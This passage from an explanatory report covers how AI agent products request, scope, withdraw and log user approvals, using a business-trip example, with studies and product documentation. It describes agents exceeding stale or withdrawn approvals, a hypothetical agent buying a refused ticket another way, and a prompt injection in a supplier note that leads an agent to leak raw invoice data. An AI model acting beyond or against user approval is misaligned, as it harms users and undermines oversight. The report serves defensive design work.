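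Approvals in agent products have often been looser than this. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories about since-fixed problems in Cursor, Claude Code and OpenClaw. In 12 of them, the product did something the approval didn't cover, even though nothing had changed since the user approved. Cursor, a programming tool, ran a command with inputs that the approval request had hidden. OpenClaw carried out an approved file transfer on a different machine. Santos-Grueiro looked specifically for such failures, so the advisories don't show how common they are.

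A trusted component also can't describe an action unless it can determine what the action does. Weng's prototype marks a command as "uninspectable" when it can't determine this. Weng tested it on 1,330 commands from a public catalogue of ways to abuse ordinary programs. The prototype identified a specific danger in 405, marked 792 as uninspectable, and let the other 133 (10.0%) through without requesting approval. It marked 87.0% of 28,798 examples of normal commands as uninspectable.

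All the abusive commands that got through used programs on the prototype's list of trusted tools. Shortening the list would catch more abuse, but it would also lead to more needless questions and more approval fatigue. Weng only assumed two important parts of the design, the protected screen and the software that intercepts every action. Weng also didn't test whether people understand the descriptions.

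An email is much easier to describe than a shell command because a mail tool's inputs are already the recipient, subject and text, which the harness can show as they are. Cloudscape Design System's *User authorized actions* (2025) suggests putting a tool's detailed inputs in an expandable section. This works for technical settings, but a recipient or an attachment should be visible without an extra click.

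### When the effect changes after the approval

Suppose the assistant wants to send the traveller's new dates to "trip-team", a mailing list at the traveller's company. When the traveller approves the email, the list contains Ana, Ben and Chloe. Before the email goes out, a colleague adds Dev, a contractor at another company. The tool call still has the same list name and text, so its fingerprint matches. But the email would now leave the company, which the traveller never agreed to.

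*Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* calls this problem "stale consent". It can arise whenever a tool call refers to something that can change. "Refund the latest order", for example, means a different refund once the customer places another order.

The paper proposes a program called EffectGuard, which works in three steps:

1. It does a trial run to find out what the call would do, without doing it. For the email, it replaces "trip-team" with the three names.
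2. It asks the user to approve those effects, so the traveller sees that the email will go to Ana, Ben and Chloe.
3. Immediately before the call runs, it works out the effects again and checks that they fall within what the user approved.

A simpler method, called snapshot locking, blocks the action if the relevant data has changed at all. The mailing list shows the difference:

| Change before sending | Approval of the tool call | Snapshot locking | EffectGuard |
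|---|---|---|---|
| None | Sends to three people | Sends to three people | Sends to three people |
| Dev joins | Sends to four people | Blocks | Blocks |
| Chloe leaves | Sends to two people | Blocks | Sends to two people |

EffectGuard allows the last email because Ana and Ben were among the approved recipients. This rule prevents an effect from growing beyond what the user approved, but the effect can still become useless. If Chloe was the person who most needed the dates, the traveller might have wanted to know that she was no longer on the list.

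In a test of 1,377 actions that language models proposed in four simulated settings, approving the tool, the session or the call's inputs led to unsafe, broader effects in 7.8% of cases. EffectGuard allowed none of these effects and blocked no harmless actions. Snapshot locking also prevented every unsafe effect but blocked some harmless actions.

They also tried replacing changeable names with fixed values, such as the three email addresses instead of the list, before asking the user. This was possible in only 49.0% of cases, and it still failed in some settings where a reference could change or the service filled in a missing value. The settings were meant to expose such failures, so 7.8% isn't an estimate of how often they happen in everyday use. Tools that required fixed values had a much lower risk of stale consent, which suggests that a mail tool should accept addresses rather than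 list names where it can.

A trial run also depends on what information a service provides. The traveller's company can look up the members of its own mailing list, but it probably can't get the members of a client's list from the client's mail server. In that case, the request should show that the address is a list and that its members are unknown.

### Which changes should cancel an approval?

If every change cancelled an approval, users would have to approve the same action repeatedly. While the traveller's ticket purchase is waiting, the airline might update the seat map or raise the fare. Both change the flight's record, but only the fare is likely to affect the traveller's decision.

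Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, compared checks that software can make just before an action. They used 16 operations from computer administration, such as deleting files and changing people's access. All three checks in the table stopped every unsafe action in the main test. They differed in how they handled 1,600 harmless changes:

| The check blocks the action if | Harmless cases blocked |
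|---|---|
| Anything in the system has changed | 100% |
| The affected record has changed | 80% |
| A condition that makes the action safe no longer holds | 0% |

The last check seems clearly best, but it works only if someone has listed the right conditions. When Zheng and colleagues added five hazards that weren't on its list, the check missed all five. The traveller's assistant could fail in the same way. If the client writes to say that Thursday is impossible, the waiting email still has the recipient and text the traveller approved, so the assistant will send it unless someone has listed a new message from the client as one of the conditions.

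The check and the action also have to happen as a single operation. In the test, when they were separate and another change arrived between them, 45.5% of actions were unsafe, which was no better than having no check.

The harness, not the model, should also store the version number of the record the agent saw. Some models wrote down a wrong number that happened to match the record after it changed. Relying on the models' numbers allowed unsafe changes in 4.9% of decisions, while relying on the harness's numbers allowed none.

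LangChain and OpenHands, two widely used toolkits for building agents, run an approved call without rechecking the approval or outside data. In one test, Santos-Grueiro changed an approval or the data it depended on while LangChain was waiting for an answer. LangChain then made 28 changes without valid permission, and adding a check prevented all of them. Five of the advisories that Santos-Grueiro collected also involved approvals that stayed in effect after a change. In one case, OpenClaw ran an approved script after someone had rewritten it.

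An agent can make its own approval out of date. All five models in the study asked to make two changes to the same customer-service ticket at once. The first change created a new version of the ticket, which the second approval didn't cover, but LangChain made both changes anyway. The study's strict rule, that any new version cancelled an approval, also caused some refusals when only an irrelevant field had changed, the problem that Zheng and colleagues measured.

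Santos-Grueiro proposes that one complete and current approval must cover an action at the moment it takes effect. Suppose the traveller approves a ticket at $500, and the fare rises to $560. The traveller approves the new fare, then withdraws that approval, but the $500 approval stays active. If the harness separately checks whether any approval is still active and whether the traveller ever approved $560, both checks pass, and it could buy a ticket at a price the traveller has turned down. Requiring a single approval to pass every check prevents this.

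An approval for a single action should also stop working after one use. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a system that ties the user's confirmation to the exact proposal and the current version of the data, and accepts that confirmation only once. The system reserves the action before running it, so the agent can't repeat the action while the outcome is unknown. If the connection drops just after the client's email goes out, the assistant can't use the same approval to send a second copy.

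### When permitted steps produce a forbidden result

Suppose a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". Instructions planted in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The request names the right file and the right recipient, and nothing will change before the email goes out. But the user can't tell from the request that the file contains the data they wanted to keep back.

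Hossain and colleagues use this example to explain the Cumulative Consent Ledger, an approval screen that connects an action with the steps before it. The screen quotes the user's original restriction word for word and shows the exact file and recipient next to the file's history. A short statement just above the buttons explains that the agent made the attachment from raw invoice rows and would now send it to the auditor. The user can open the recorded events that support this statement. The screen leaves the user to decide whether the action breaks the restriction.

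A monitor supplies the information by recording what the agent's tools actually do, without relying on the agent's explanations. When the agent creates a file z′ from the inputs z₁ to zₖ, the monitor keeps all their sources:

L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ)

Here L is the set of sources that a file may draw on. It includes every source the agent might have copied from, because the monitor can't determine which ones it did copy from. ConLeash takes a similar approach when it passes a "sensitive" mark from one file to the next. Before a consequential action, the monitor compares the result with the user's restriction and returns "allowed", "violation" or, if its records are incomplete, "unknown".

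Hossain and colleagues tested the screen with 80 volunteers, who made 960 decisions. They divided the volunteers equally among four screens, and each volunteer judged six safe requests and six unsafe ones:

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Prompt with the exact inputs | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
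| Inputs, original restriction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Cumulative Consent Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The full log and the ledger contained the same facts, so comparing them tests whether the ledger's arrangement helps. After statistical adjustment, people using the ledger approved unsafe requests 7.9 percentage points less often than people using the full log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points less to 3.8 points more. The ledger probably helps, but the study is too small to confirm this. Giving people more information produced the larger drop in unsafe approvals, from 55.0% to 32.5%.

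The ledger didn't help when a violation depended on a chain of steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests with either screen. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short to explain these cases, and that a diagram of the steps might work better.

The extra detail also has drawbacks, which would be larger in ordinary use, where most requests are safe. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 requests are unsafe and people behave as they did in the study. Replacing the plain prompt with the ledger would stop about 6 more unsafe actions, but it would also lead users to refuse about 57 more safe ones and spend almost five more hours deciding. These numbers are rough, because people would probably behave differently if unsafe requests were rare. But they suggest saving the ledger for actions with serious consequences, especially where the user has set a restriction.

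The participants always saw accurate statements, but a real product would depend on the monitor to produce them. In a separate test, the monitor identified 107 of 120 violations (89.2%), missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It raised five false alarms in 120 harmless cases.

The researchers also let the monitor block actions without asking anyone. This reduced the share of attacks in which the agent did something unauthorised from 43.3% to 5.0% for one agent and from 48.3% to 5.8% for another. Each agent completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks. When a restriction is clear enough for software to check, such as "summary totals only", blocking violations seems better than hoping the user will notice them.

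With incomplete records of the agent's actions, the monitor found 63.8% of the violations that built up over several steps, compared with 86.2% normally. Blocking every "unknown" case then reduced the share of legitimate tasks completed to 76.7%. Hossain and colleagues suggest showing these cases to the user instead, along with what evidence is missing. They haven't yet tested whether people notice when the ledger's statement is wrong.

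### How long should a yes last?

A lasting permission has to specify both what it covers and how long it lasts. Microsoft's *Explore Agentic Development* explains that Visual Studio Code users can approve an exact command, any command with the same beginning, or all commands. They separately choose whether the approval lasts for the session, for the project or always. Approval of an exact command can still be broad if it lasts long enough. A command to run the tests may be harmless today, but the tests could contain different code next month.

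| Duration | Good for | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| One action | Emails to outsiders, purchases, public posts | Too many questions if the agent repeats the action often |
| One session | Repeated edits during one piece of work | The permission outlasts the step that needed it |
| Always | Routine lookups of harmless information | The user forgets the permission, or circumstances change |

The seller whose agent gave a buyer his home address ran into the last of these risks because he had chosen "always allow" when he first connected the agent.

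Products differ in how long an approval lasts and what it covers. Anthropic explains that when a Claude Code user chooses "don't ask again", approval for a shell command normally lasts permanently within the project, while approval for file edits ends with the session. This is a little surprising, since a shell command can do more damage than an edit, but the saved rule covers only the commands named in the prompt. According to *Permission modes*, the documentation for the data company Snowflake's agent, approval for some database commands covers only the specific statement the user saw, and a different target or input triggers a new request. OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* lists confirming a trade as a separate step, so connecting a brokerage account doesn't approve one.

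A lasting permission can be real consent to a later action. According to Santos-Grueiro, "Allow Always" is valid if the system has recorded exactly what it covers and checks every input of each new action against that record. Under "Always allow emails to Maria at the client's company, without attachments", the harness can check each email's recipient and whether it has attachments, but under "Always allow email" it can check almost nothing except the tool's name.

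### When a permission has served its purpose

Sessions can continue long after the reason for a permission has gone. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Lingering Authority*, argues that temporary access should end with the subtask that justified it. The paper describes PORTICO, a program that controls which abilities a coding agent has at each stage of a task. In one example, the agent needs to edit a second file to finish a change. PORTICO grants access to that file, then revokes that access when the tests pass. The file's name may still be in the agent's memory, but the agent can't open the file without a new grant.

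PORTICO refused all ten attempts to reuse access after a subtask had ended, while a version that never withdrew access allowed all ten. This mostly confirms that PORTICO works as designed, since the other version had no way to refuse. The more useful finding is that withdrawing access didn't change the number of tasks the agent completed.

For this to work, someone has to define in advance which event ends the permission. For a coding agent, passing tests are a clear signal that it should end. For the business trip, permission to read the client's emails might end when the client confirms Thursday. A request such as "help me with this client" has no obvious end, so an expiry date would work better.

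### How can a user withdraw a yes?

Withdrawing permission is easy in some products. Microsoft's *Use tools in chat* describes a command that clears every saved tool approval in Visual Studio Code, and GitHub's *Allowing tools* describes a similar command for its Copilot agent. Claude Code lists the user's permission rules and lets the user remove a single rule. The removal now takes effect from Claude's next tool call, whereas in older versions it took effect only after Claude had finished its turn.

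Other products make access harder to revoke. When Michael and Roesner tested Claude Cowork in 2026, they found no way within the app to revoke its access to a folder. New sessions started without that access, but an old session still had it when reopened. As far as they could tell, the only ways to remove it permanently were to use the operating system's controls, where available, or to uninstall the app.

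A withdrawal of approval also has to reach work already under way. In one of Santos-Grueiro's studies, agents prepared changes while someone withdrew their approval or altered a fact it depended on. When the agents weren't told, GPT-5.6 Sol made an unauthorised change in 25 of 36 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 30. A notice cut these numbers to 1 and 0. Two smaller models improved less, from 34 to 10 and from 26 to 15. Products should therefore tell the agent about a withdrawal, but the harness or the receiving service still has to block any action that is no longer approved.

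Agents with long-term memory may also keep acting on a permission after the user withdraws it. If the assistant has saved a note that it may email the client freely, changing the setting won't necessarily remove the note. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) tested nine models whose memory contained a withdrawn policy. When the researchers filtered out the old policy before the model could read it, the model used a dangerous tool in 2.2% of 360 trials. When they left the policy in memory and only blocked dangerous commands, it did so in 17.2%, which was not statistically different from the rate with no defence.

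The blocking rule looked for dangerous commands, not withdrawn permissions, so a harness that records when the traveller withdraws permission to send email could still stop the message. But the old note might lead the assistant to contact the client through a tool the rule doesn't cover. Withdrawing permission should therefore also remove or correct anything in memory that depends on it.

Withdrawing consent cannot recall an email that has already gone out. The settings page should make clear that withdrawal affects only future actions, and the agent should tell the user if an action finished before the withdrawal took effect.

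### A specimen request for the email to the client

For the business trip, a request could look like this:

> Send this email to one person outside your company?
>
> To: Maria Ortiz, maria.ortiz@client.example. No other recipients or attachments.
>
> Subject: Moving our meeting to Thursday
>
> Text: "Dear Maria, could we move our meeting from Tuesday, March 9 to Thursday, March 11, at 10:00?"
>
> You asked: "Move my trip from Tuesday to Thursday."
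>
> Information used: your calendar and the public conference website.
>
> You can't recall this email after it goes out.
>
> Your approval covers this email once. The assistant will ask again if the recipient, subject, text or attachments change, or if Maria writes to you first. If you don't answer by 5 p.m. today, it won't send the email.
>
> [Don't send] [Edit] [Send once]

The harness should copy the recipient, subject and text directly from the tool call, and take the traveller's instruction from the chat. The line about sources should come from the harness's own records. The traveller can see from this line that a public website influenced the email, which gives them a reason to check the date.

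The request has no "always allow" button, because the traveller can't yet know what later emails will contain. Cloudscape Design System advises against preselecting the approve button for risky actions, since a stray press of Enter could confirm one. It also recommends cancelling a request that the user never answers and reporting that nothing happened.

Cloudscape suggests requiring an extra confirmation, such as a typed phrase, for actions that users can't undo. That makes sense before deleting a database, but it would be excessive for a short email about a meeting. The traveller has already seen the whole message, and typing a phrase for every email would soon become a habit too.

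If the trip affected ten clients, ten separate requests would be tedious. The payment rules let a payer approve a batch of payments if the authorisation code is specific to the total amount and the named payees. The assistant could likewise show all ten recipients and messages in one request, with an approval that covers only those emails. If a message then changed, the assistant would need new approval before sending it.

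## How is a consent decision recorded for later review?

Suppose the traveller finds a $500 airline charge on a card statement and doesn't remember approving it. The airline wants to keep the money, and the traveller's employer wants to know whether the assistant broke a rule. To settle this, they need a consent record that shows what the assistant proposed, what the traveller saw, and which rule required the assistant to ask. It should also show who or what answered, when, how long the approval lasted, what the assistant did, and what resulted.

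The chat alone would be poor evidence of the user's consent. The assistant may have written "Your ticket is booked, as you approved", but that is its own account and could be wrong.

### A specimen record for the ticket

A record of the purchase could look like this, with invented details:

| Field | Entry | Dispute it helps settle |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | "Move my trip from Tuesday to Thursday." | Did the traveller ask for something that needed a new ticket? |
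| Proposed action | Buy one Example Air ticket for March 11 for $500, with the card ending 4242 | What did the assistant want to buy? |
| Fingerprint of the action | 7c1e…90 | Did the purchase change after the approval? |
| Request as shown | Saved copy of the screen, including "No refunds" | Did the request disclose that the ticket was non-refundable? |
| Rule | "Ask before every purchase", version 3, set by the traveller on January 12 | Did the assistant have to ask? |
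| Decided by | The traveller's account, confirmed by a face scan on their phone | Did someone else, or an automated reviewer, approve it? |
| Decision and times | Shown on March 2 at 2:05:40 p.m., approved at 2:06:05 p.m. | Did the approval come before the purchase? |
| Scope and expiry | This purchase, once, until 5 p.m. the same day | Did the approval cover a second ticket? |
| What ran | One purchase request at 2:06:07 p.m., after a check that the fare and the approval still held | Did the assistant buy twice, or use an outdated approval? |
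| Result | The airline's booking reference and receipt for $500 | Did the purchase succeed, and at what price? |
| Later events | Approval withdrawn at 2:20 p.m.; the assistant replied that the purchase had already gone through | Did the assistant ignore a withdrawal? |

The harness should fill in most of these fields from its own data, and the result should come from the airline. The rule needs a version number because the traveller may change it later, and a reviewer has to know which version applied on March 2.

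### Refusals, expiries and automatic approvals

A record is also useful when the user's refusal blocks an action. If the traveller refuses the ticket and the assistant then buys it through a travel agency, the recorded refusal is the main evidence that the assistant did something wrong.

| What happened | What the record should add |
|---|---|
| The traveller refused | The time, any comment, and what the assistant did next |
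| The request expired | The deadline, and confirmation that nothing ran |
| A standing permission covered the action | A link to the original permission and its exact scope |
| An automated reviewer approved | The reviewer's version, its reason, and the policy it applied |
| The traveller withdrew approval in time | The time of the withdrawal, and confirmation that the harness blocked the purchase |
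| The connection failed during the purchase | Whether the airline confirmed a booking before any second attempt |

In the case of the seller whose agent gave a buyer his home address, a link to the original permission would have pointed to his "always allow" setting.

Users also need to see the outcome without opening a log file. Cloudscape Design System recommends leaving each decision and its scope in the conversation after the approval dialog closes. Its labels are "Approved", "Rejected", "Approved automatically" and "Request expired". Without the "Approved automatically" label, a user who scrolls back could mistake an automatic approval for their own.

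### What Codex records

Codex can export its activity through OpenTelemetry, a common standard for sending software logs to a monitoring system. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, this export is off by default. When an organisation turns it on, Codex logs whether each tool call was approved or denied, and whether the decision came from the user or a configuration setting. A code change in March 2026 added a separate label for approvals by the automated reviewer. Another log entry records whether the tool succeeded, how long it took, and part of its output.

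The log leaves out the text of users' prompts by default. OpenAI recommends including it only if company policy permits storing it, since prompts can contain source code and sensitive data. But a reviewer who has only the approval and the command may not be able to tell why the agent tried to run it.

The sample settings in OpenAI's account of its own use of Codex record users' prompts. An alert from security software on an employee's computer can show that a program started or a file changed, but not what the employee had asked for. An AI agent therefore examines the original request, the approvals, the tool results and any blocked network connections. It sends its analysis to the security team, who decide whether the event was expected, an honest mistake or something worse.

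Codex also keeps usage counts. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* lists five outcomes for an approval request: approved, approved with an amendment, approved for the session, denied, and aborted. A reviewer could use the counts to spot a team that approves everything, but they are recorded by tool, not by command, so the reviewer can't use them to settle a dispute about one action.

Auto-review leaves a more detailed record. OpenAI says that the reviewer gives a reason for each decision and that Codex saves review transcripts on the user's computer by default. In the Codex app, a review can also show a risk level and an assessment of whether the user authorised the action. That assessment is worth keeping because Anthropic found that its own reviewer usually recognised danger but misjudged what the user had permitted.

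### What Claude Code records

Anthropic's *Monitoring* describes a similar export for Claude Code, which is also off until someone configures it. Each permission decision produces an entry with the tool's name, the answer and one of six sources:

| Source | Meaning in an ordinary interactive session | What the entry leaves unclear |
|---|---|---|
| config | Claude Code decided without asking | Which rule, setting, mode or earlier session approval applied |
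| hook | A custom script decided | Why the script decided as it did |
| user_permanent | The user chose "don't ask again" | – |
| user_temporary | The user chose "yes" | Whether the answer covered one call or, for some file requests, the whole session |
| user_abort | The user closed the prompt without answering | – |
| user_reject | The user chose "no" | – |

The "config" label covers a rule set by the user's employer, a permission the user saved months ago, and decisions based on the active permission mode, all of which a person checking the record would want to tell apart. The list has no separate label for auto mode's reviewer. A different entry records changes of permission mode, such as a switch to bypassing all prompts, which can help that person work out what happened.

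The labels also depend on the type of session. In an interactive session, a later call under a saved permission appears as "config". In a session that another program runs, the same call appears as "user_permanent", although the user made no new decision. Counting each "user_permanent" entry as a new decision would therefore overestimate how often the user was asked.

Claude Code logs from before version 2.1.216 can show a refusal that the user never gave. If the software that was supposed to collect the user's answer failed, those versions logged the failure as "user_reject". Newer versions log it as "config", which no longer attributes the failure to the user but still makes it look like the result of an ordinary rule.

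By default, the log omits commands and other inputs. An organisation can include them, but Claude Code shortens any value over 512 characters in the tool-input field. For a connected mail tool, the decision entry names only the server and the tool. The recipient and text appear in the result entry, which Claude Code writes only if the tool runs. If the traveller refused an email to the client, the log would show that they refused the mail tool but not what the email said.

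The local transcript may fill that gap. Its entries share an identifier with the log, so a reviewer can match the two, but Anthropic warns that the transcript's format changes between versions. In describing their approval entries, neither company mentions a copy of the request as the user saw it. Without that copy, a reviewer can't check whether the traveller's screen included "No refunds".

The logs an organisation exports from Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, include prompts and tool details. According to Anthropic, an administrator must first set up the export. If the organisation restricts network access and hasn't allowed the log system's address, Cowork drops the entries without warning. An administrator should therefore run a test action and check that its entry arrives.

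### Who can read the logs, and for how long?

Exported logs go to a system the organisation chooses, so its security staff can usually read them, and the organisation decides how long to keep them. Transcripts stored on the user's computer are easier for the user to open, but they are more likely to be lost.

| Record | Where it is | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Codex transcripts | User's computer | The user can turn them off or set a size limit, after which Codex drops the oldest entries |
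| Claude Code transcripts | User's computer | 30 days, unless the user or organisation changes the setting |
| Exported logs from Codex, Claude Code or Cowork | Organisation's log system | As long as the organisation chooses |
| OpenAI's compliance logs | OpenAI, for export by the customer | Up to 30 days |

OpenAI's compliance logs are for business and education customers. For Codex, OpenAI's *Governance* says the logs include prompts, responses, users, times and models, but doesn't mention approval decisions. The logs exclude Codex use paid for through an API key instead of a ChatGPT account. OpenAI advises customers who need a longer history to keep downloading the logs, because it can't recover deleted data.

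Thirty days is a short time to keep the assistant's transcript of a purchase. The traveller might not see the charge until the next card statement, and the transcript could be deleted by then.

The person under review may also control the log. In Claude Code, a developer can turn off log export unless the organisation locks that setting. The log also doesn't always identify the developer. It includes their email address if they sign in with a Claude account, but if Claude Code uses an API key, the log identifies only the installation and session, and the organisation has to add the person's name itself.

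### Making a log hard to alter

An ordinary log file is weak evidence against anyone who can edit it. An append-only log is stronger because it accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to old ones. If the traveller withdraws an approval, the system adds an entry for the withdrawal and leaves the original approval in place. OpenAI moved towards this kind of log in December 2025. An update to its *New compliance and administrative tools for ChatGPT Enterprise* (2024) describes the compliance logs as immutable files that each cover a period of time.

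A hash chain lets other people check for changes. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from some data, and even a small change to the data produces a different one. Each entry's fingerprint depends on the entry itself and on the fingerprint before it:

hₙ = H(rₙ, hₙ₋₁)

The function H combines the new entry, rₙ, with the previous fingerprint, hₙ₋₁, to produce the new entry's fingerprint. If someone changes entry 40 from "Rejected" to "Approved", the fingerprints for that entry and every later one no longer match.

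Someone who controls the whole log could still recompute every fingerprint from entry 40 onward, or delete the last few entries. To help detect this, the system can regularly send the latest fingerprint to someone else, such as the traveller's employer. A rewritten log would then not match the employer's copy. The chain can't reveal a decision that the harness never logged, or correct an entry that was false from the start.

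A digital signature is evidence of who made an entry. The signer creates it with a private key that nobody else should have, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If the traveller's phone signs the approval, the company behind the assistant can't create that signature later on its own. A signature from the company's server proves only that the company recorded an approval.

### A grant that must match the action

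The logs described so far don't affect whether an action runs. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Intent to Execution Grant*, propose a design called EBL-Core, in which the record of the decision is a condition for the action. They write the decision as a function:

Γ_K(P, I, x, Ev, Ctx, t) → (d, r, π)

For the ticket, the symbols could stand for the following:

- K is a set of fixed rules, such as "never buy anything without approval".
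- P is the current set of operating rules, which can add requirements but can't weaken K.
- I is the traveller's request in a structured form, and x is the exact purchase.
- Ev is the evidence, such as the traveller's approval and the current fare.
- Ctx is any other relevant circumstance, and t is the time.
- d is the decision, r is a code for the reason, and π is the reasoning that leads from the inputs to the decision.

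The system allows a purchase only if all the required evidence is valid. If the approval is missing, has expired or conflicts with other evidence, the system refuses the purchase and records which of these problems it found. A second program can later check π against the stored inputs, so a reviewer doesn't have to rely on the first program alone.

If the decision is "allow", the system writes a fixed record of the inputs and the result. This record doesn't permit anything by itself, but another component can use it to issue an execution grant for that one purchase. The grant starts as "issued" and ends as "consumed", "expired" or "revoked", all of which are final. The system checks the grant again when it is used. If the fare has risen from $500 to $560, the purchase no longer matches the grant, and the system has to make a new decision.

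Wu and colleagues built a small version for financial transfers. It gave the expected result in 34 fixed test cases and in 15 checks that involved changed actions or the life of a grant. They also ran 100 trials in which 32 attempts to use the same grant arrived at once, and exactly one succeeded each time. In another 100 trials, a withdrawal competed with an attempt to use the grant, and every trial ended in a valid state.

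This shows that the design can run and can prevent a double purchase on a small scale. The prototype keeps its grants in memory, and the researchers, who work for a security company, don't present it as ready for real use. They also acknowledge that the design can't establish whether the structured request matches what the person wanted, or whether the evidence is true. It also can't ensure that every purchase goes through the check. If the assistant has the traveller's airline password, for example, it may be able to buy a ticket without a grant.

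### One purchase under Google's Agent Payments Protocol

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses signed records, mainly ones called mandates, for purchases by agents. A checkout mandate authorises the purchase of particular items, and a payment mandate authorises payment for them.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires the user to approve these on a "trusted surface", a screen that runs on ordinary code and not on a language model. The other participants are the shopping agent, the merchant, the merchant's payment processor, and a credential provider, which supplies the means of payment. If the traveller is present, the ticket purchase would follow the steps in AP2's *Flow Examples*:

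1. The assistant chooses a flight, and the airline sends back a signed description of the order.
2. The assistant prepares both mandates and passes them to the trusted surface.
3. The trusted surface shows their contents. The traveller agrees and confirms their identity, for instance with a fingerprint scan.
4. The trusted surface signs both mandates. The payment mandate includes a hash of the airline's order, so nobody can use it to pay for a different one.
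5. The credential provider checks the payment mandate and issues a token for this purchase.
6. The airline checks the checkout mandate against the current order and starts the payment. The payment processor checks that the payment and the order belong together.
7. The airline and the payment processor each return a signed receipt, which contains a hash of the mandate it refers to.

These documents would cover much of the specimen record. AP2's *Payment Mandate* has fields for the payee, the amount, the payment card and an optional expiry time. AP2's *Checkout Mandate* contains the merchant's signed order, which can include the refund policy. But the mandates don't include a screenshot or the rule that made the assistant ask for consent. AP2 treats verified mandates as evidence of what the user saw, which is reasonable only if the trusted surface displayed them correctly.

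The user can also approve a purchase in advance. In AP2's worked example, a user who wants a pair of limited-edition sneakers signs "open" mandates that allow one pair from one merchant, for at most $200, within an hour. The agent finds the sneakers for $199 and uses its own key to sign "closed" mandates for that exact order. The merchant and the payment companies check the order against the user's limits. The merchant can return an error that brings the user back to approve the final order themselves.

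If the buyer later disputes the charge, the two sets of mandates show what the buyer allowed and what the agent chose, but not whether the agent chose well. For example, the traveller's open mandate might allow any of several Thursday flights under $550. If the agent picked the 5 a.m. flight, the record would prove that the traveller had allowed it, though they might never have chosen it themselves.

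How much a consent record proves also depends on who signed it. AP2 lets the trusted surface sign with the user's own credential or with a key that belongs to the agent's provider. In the sneaker example, the open mandates name a provider's key. A provider's signature is useful evidence for a merchant that trusts the provider. It is much weaker in a dispute between the user and the provider, because it is only the provider's claim that the user agreed.

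Small details in a signed record can also cause disputes. AP2 defines the maximum price in cents, and the sneaker example correctly uses 20000 for $200. Another example in the same document gives a maximum of 100.50. A program that follows the definition would either reject that value or read it as about one dollar.

To use the mandates as evidence, a reviewer has to recompute the hashes and confirm that each receipt matches its mandate. The reviewer also has to obtain the documents, but AP2 doesn't specify how long anyone must keep them or how to request them. The airline and the assistant may hold the checkout mandate, while the payment companies hold the payment mandate. If the airline and the assistant both delete their copies, the traveller can prove how much they agreed to pay but perhaps not for which flight.

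### What the law and standards ask

Article 7(1) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an organisation that relies on consent to process personal data to be able to demonstrate that the person consented. Consent to data processing is different from approval of an agent's action. When an assistant buys a plane ticket, the airline usually needs the traveller's name to fulfil the contract, so it doesn't normally rely on consent to process it. A record that the traveller approved the purchase wouldn't show that they had agreed to receive the airline's marketing. The traveller's approval also couldn't count as consent from a client whose email the assistant read.

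Article 7(3) of the GDPR lets people withdraw their consent at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as giving it. Withdrawal doesn't make earlier processing unlawful, so a consent record has to show when the consent began and when it ended.

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires systems it classifies as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants, to be able to record events automatically. Articles 19 and 26 require the companies that provide and use such systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. A company that relied on OpenAI's 30-day compliance logs for such a system would have to download them to meet this requirement.

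Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system, override its output, stop it, and stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much. It doesn't require a person to approve every action. An ordinary travel assistant probably wouldn't count as high-risk, but an agent that ranks job applicants could.

The Act as adopted in 2024 set August 2, 2026 as the start date for most of these high-risk duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to December 2, 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

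ISO/IEC TS 27560, a voluntary international specification published in 2023, describes a common structure for recording a person's consent to data processing and for a receipt the person can keep. Like Article 7(1), it concerns personal data, but a designer could borrow the receipt for agents, so that the traveller has a copy of each approval even if the assistant's company deletes its own.

### Valid records of careless clicks

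A complete record can prove that someone pressed "approve" on the traveller's phone, but not that they understood the request. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, a perfect logging system would have recorded every approval of an unsafe request as valid.

The times in the record give a reviewer some indication of whether the user considered the decision. The traveller in the specimen took 25 seconds, which is long enough to read a short request. An answer after half a second, or the fiftieth approval in an hour, would be much weaker evidence. The saved screen also helps, because the reviewer can judge whether a careful person could have understood it.

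A record that relies on the agent's description can also be wrong. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, an agent's activity list showed the wrong date for a click. If the traveller's assistant made that mistake, a log copied from its list would support the wrong side of the dispute. The purchase request and the airline's receipt would show the real date.

More detailed records also expose more private data. A full log of the traveller's approvals would show where they went, whom they wrote to and perhaps which clinic they visited. It would also include messages from people who never agreed to appear in it. OpenAI advises organisations to treat tool inputs and outputs as sensitive and to limit who can read them. Anthropic warns that even the selected inputs in its logs may contain sensitive data.

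One compromise is to store the details and the proof separately. The employer's log could contain the decision, the time and a fingerprint of the email to the client, while the full text stays in the traveller's account. In a dispute, the traveller could produce the email, and the fingerprint would show whether it was the original.

A fingerprint alone doesn't always hide the data, because if there are only a few plausible messages, someone could compute the fingerprint of each and look for a match. AP2 guards against this by requiring the merchant to sign each order with a method that includes a random element, so identical orders have different fingerprints. An employer's log could add a random value to each email for the same reason, and the traveller would keep that value with the text.

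The storage period can also depend on the action. The record of a routine calendar lookup may be needed for only a few days. For the ticket, the employer could keep the decision and the receipt with its expense records, and delete the copy of the traveller's screen once the time for disputing the charge has passed.
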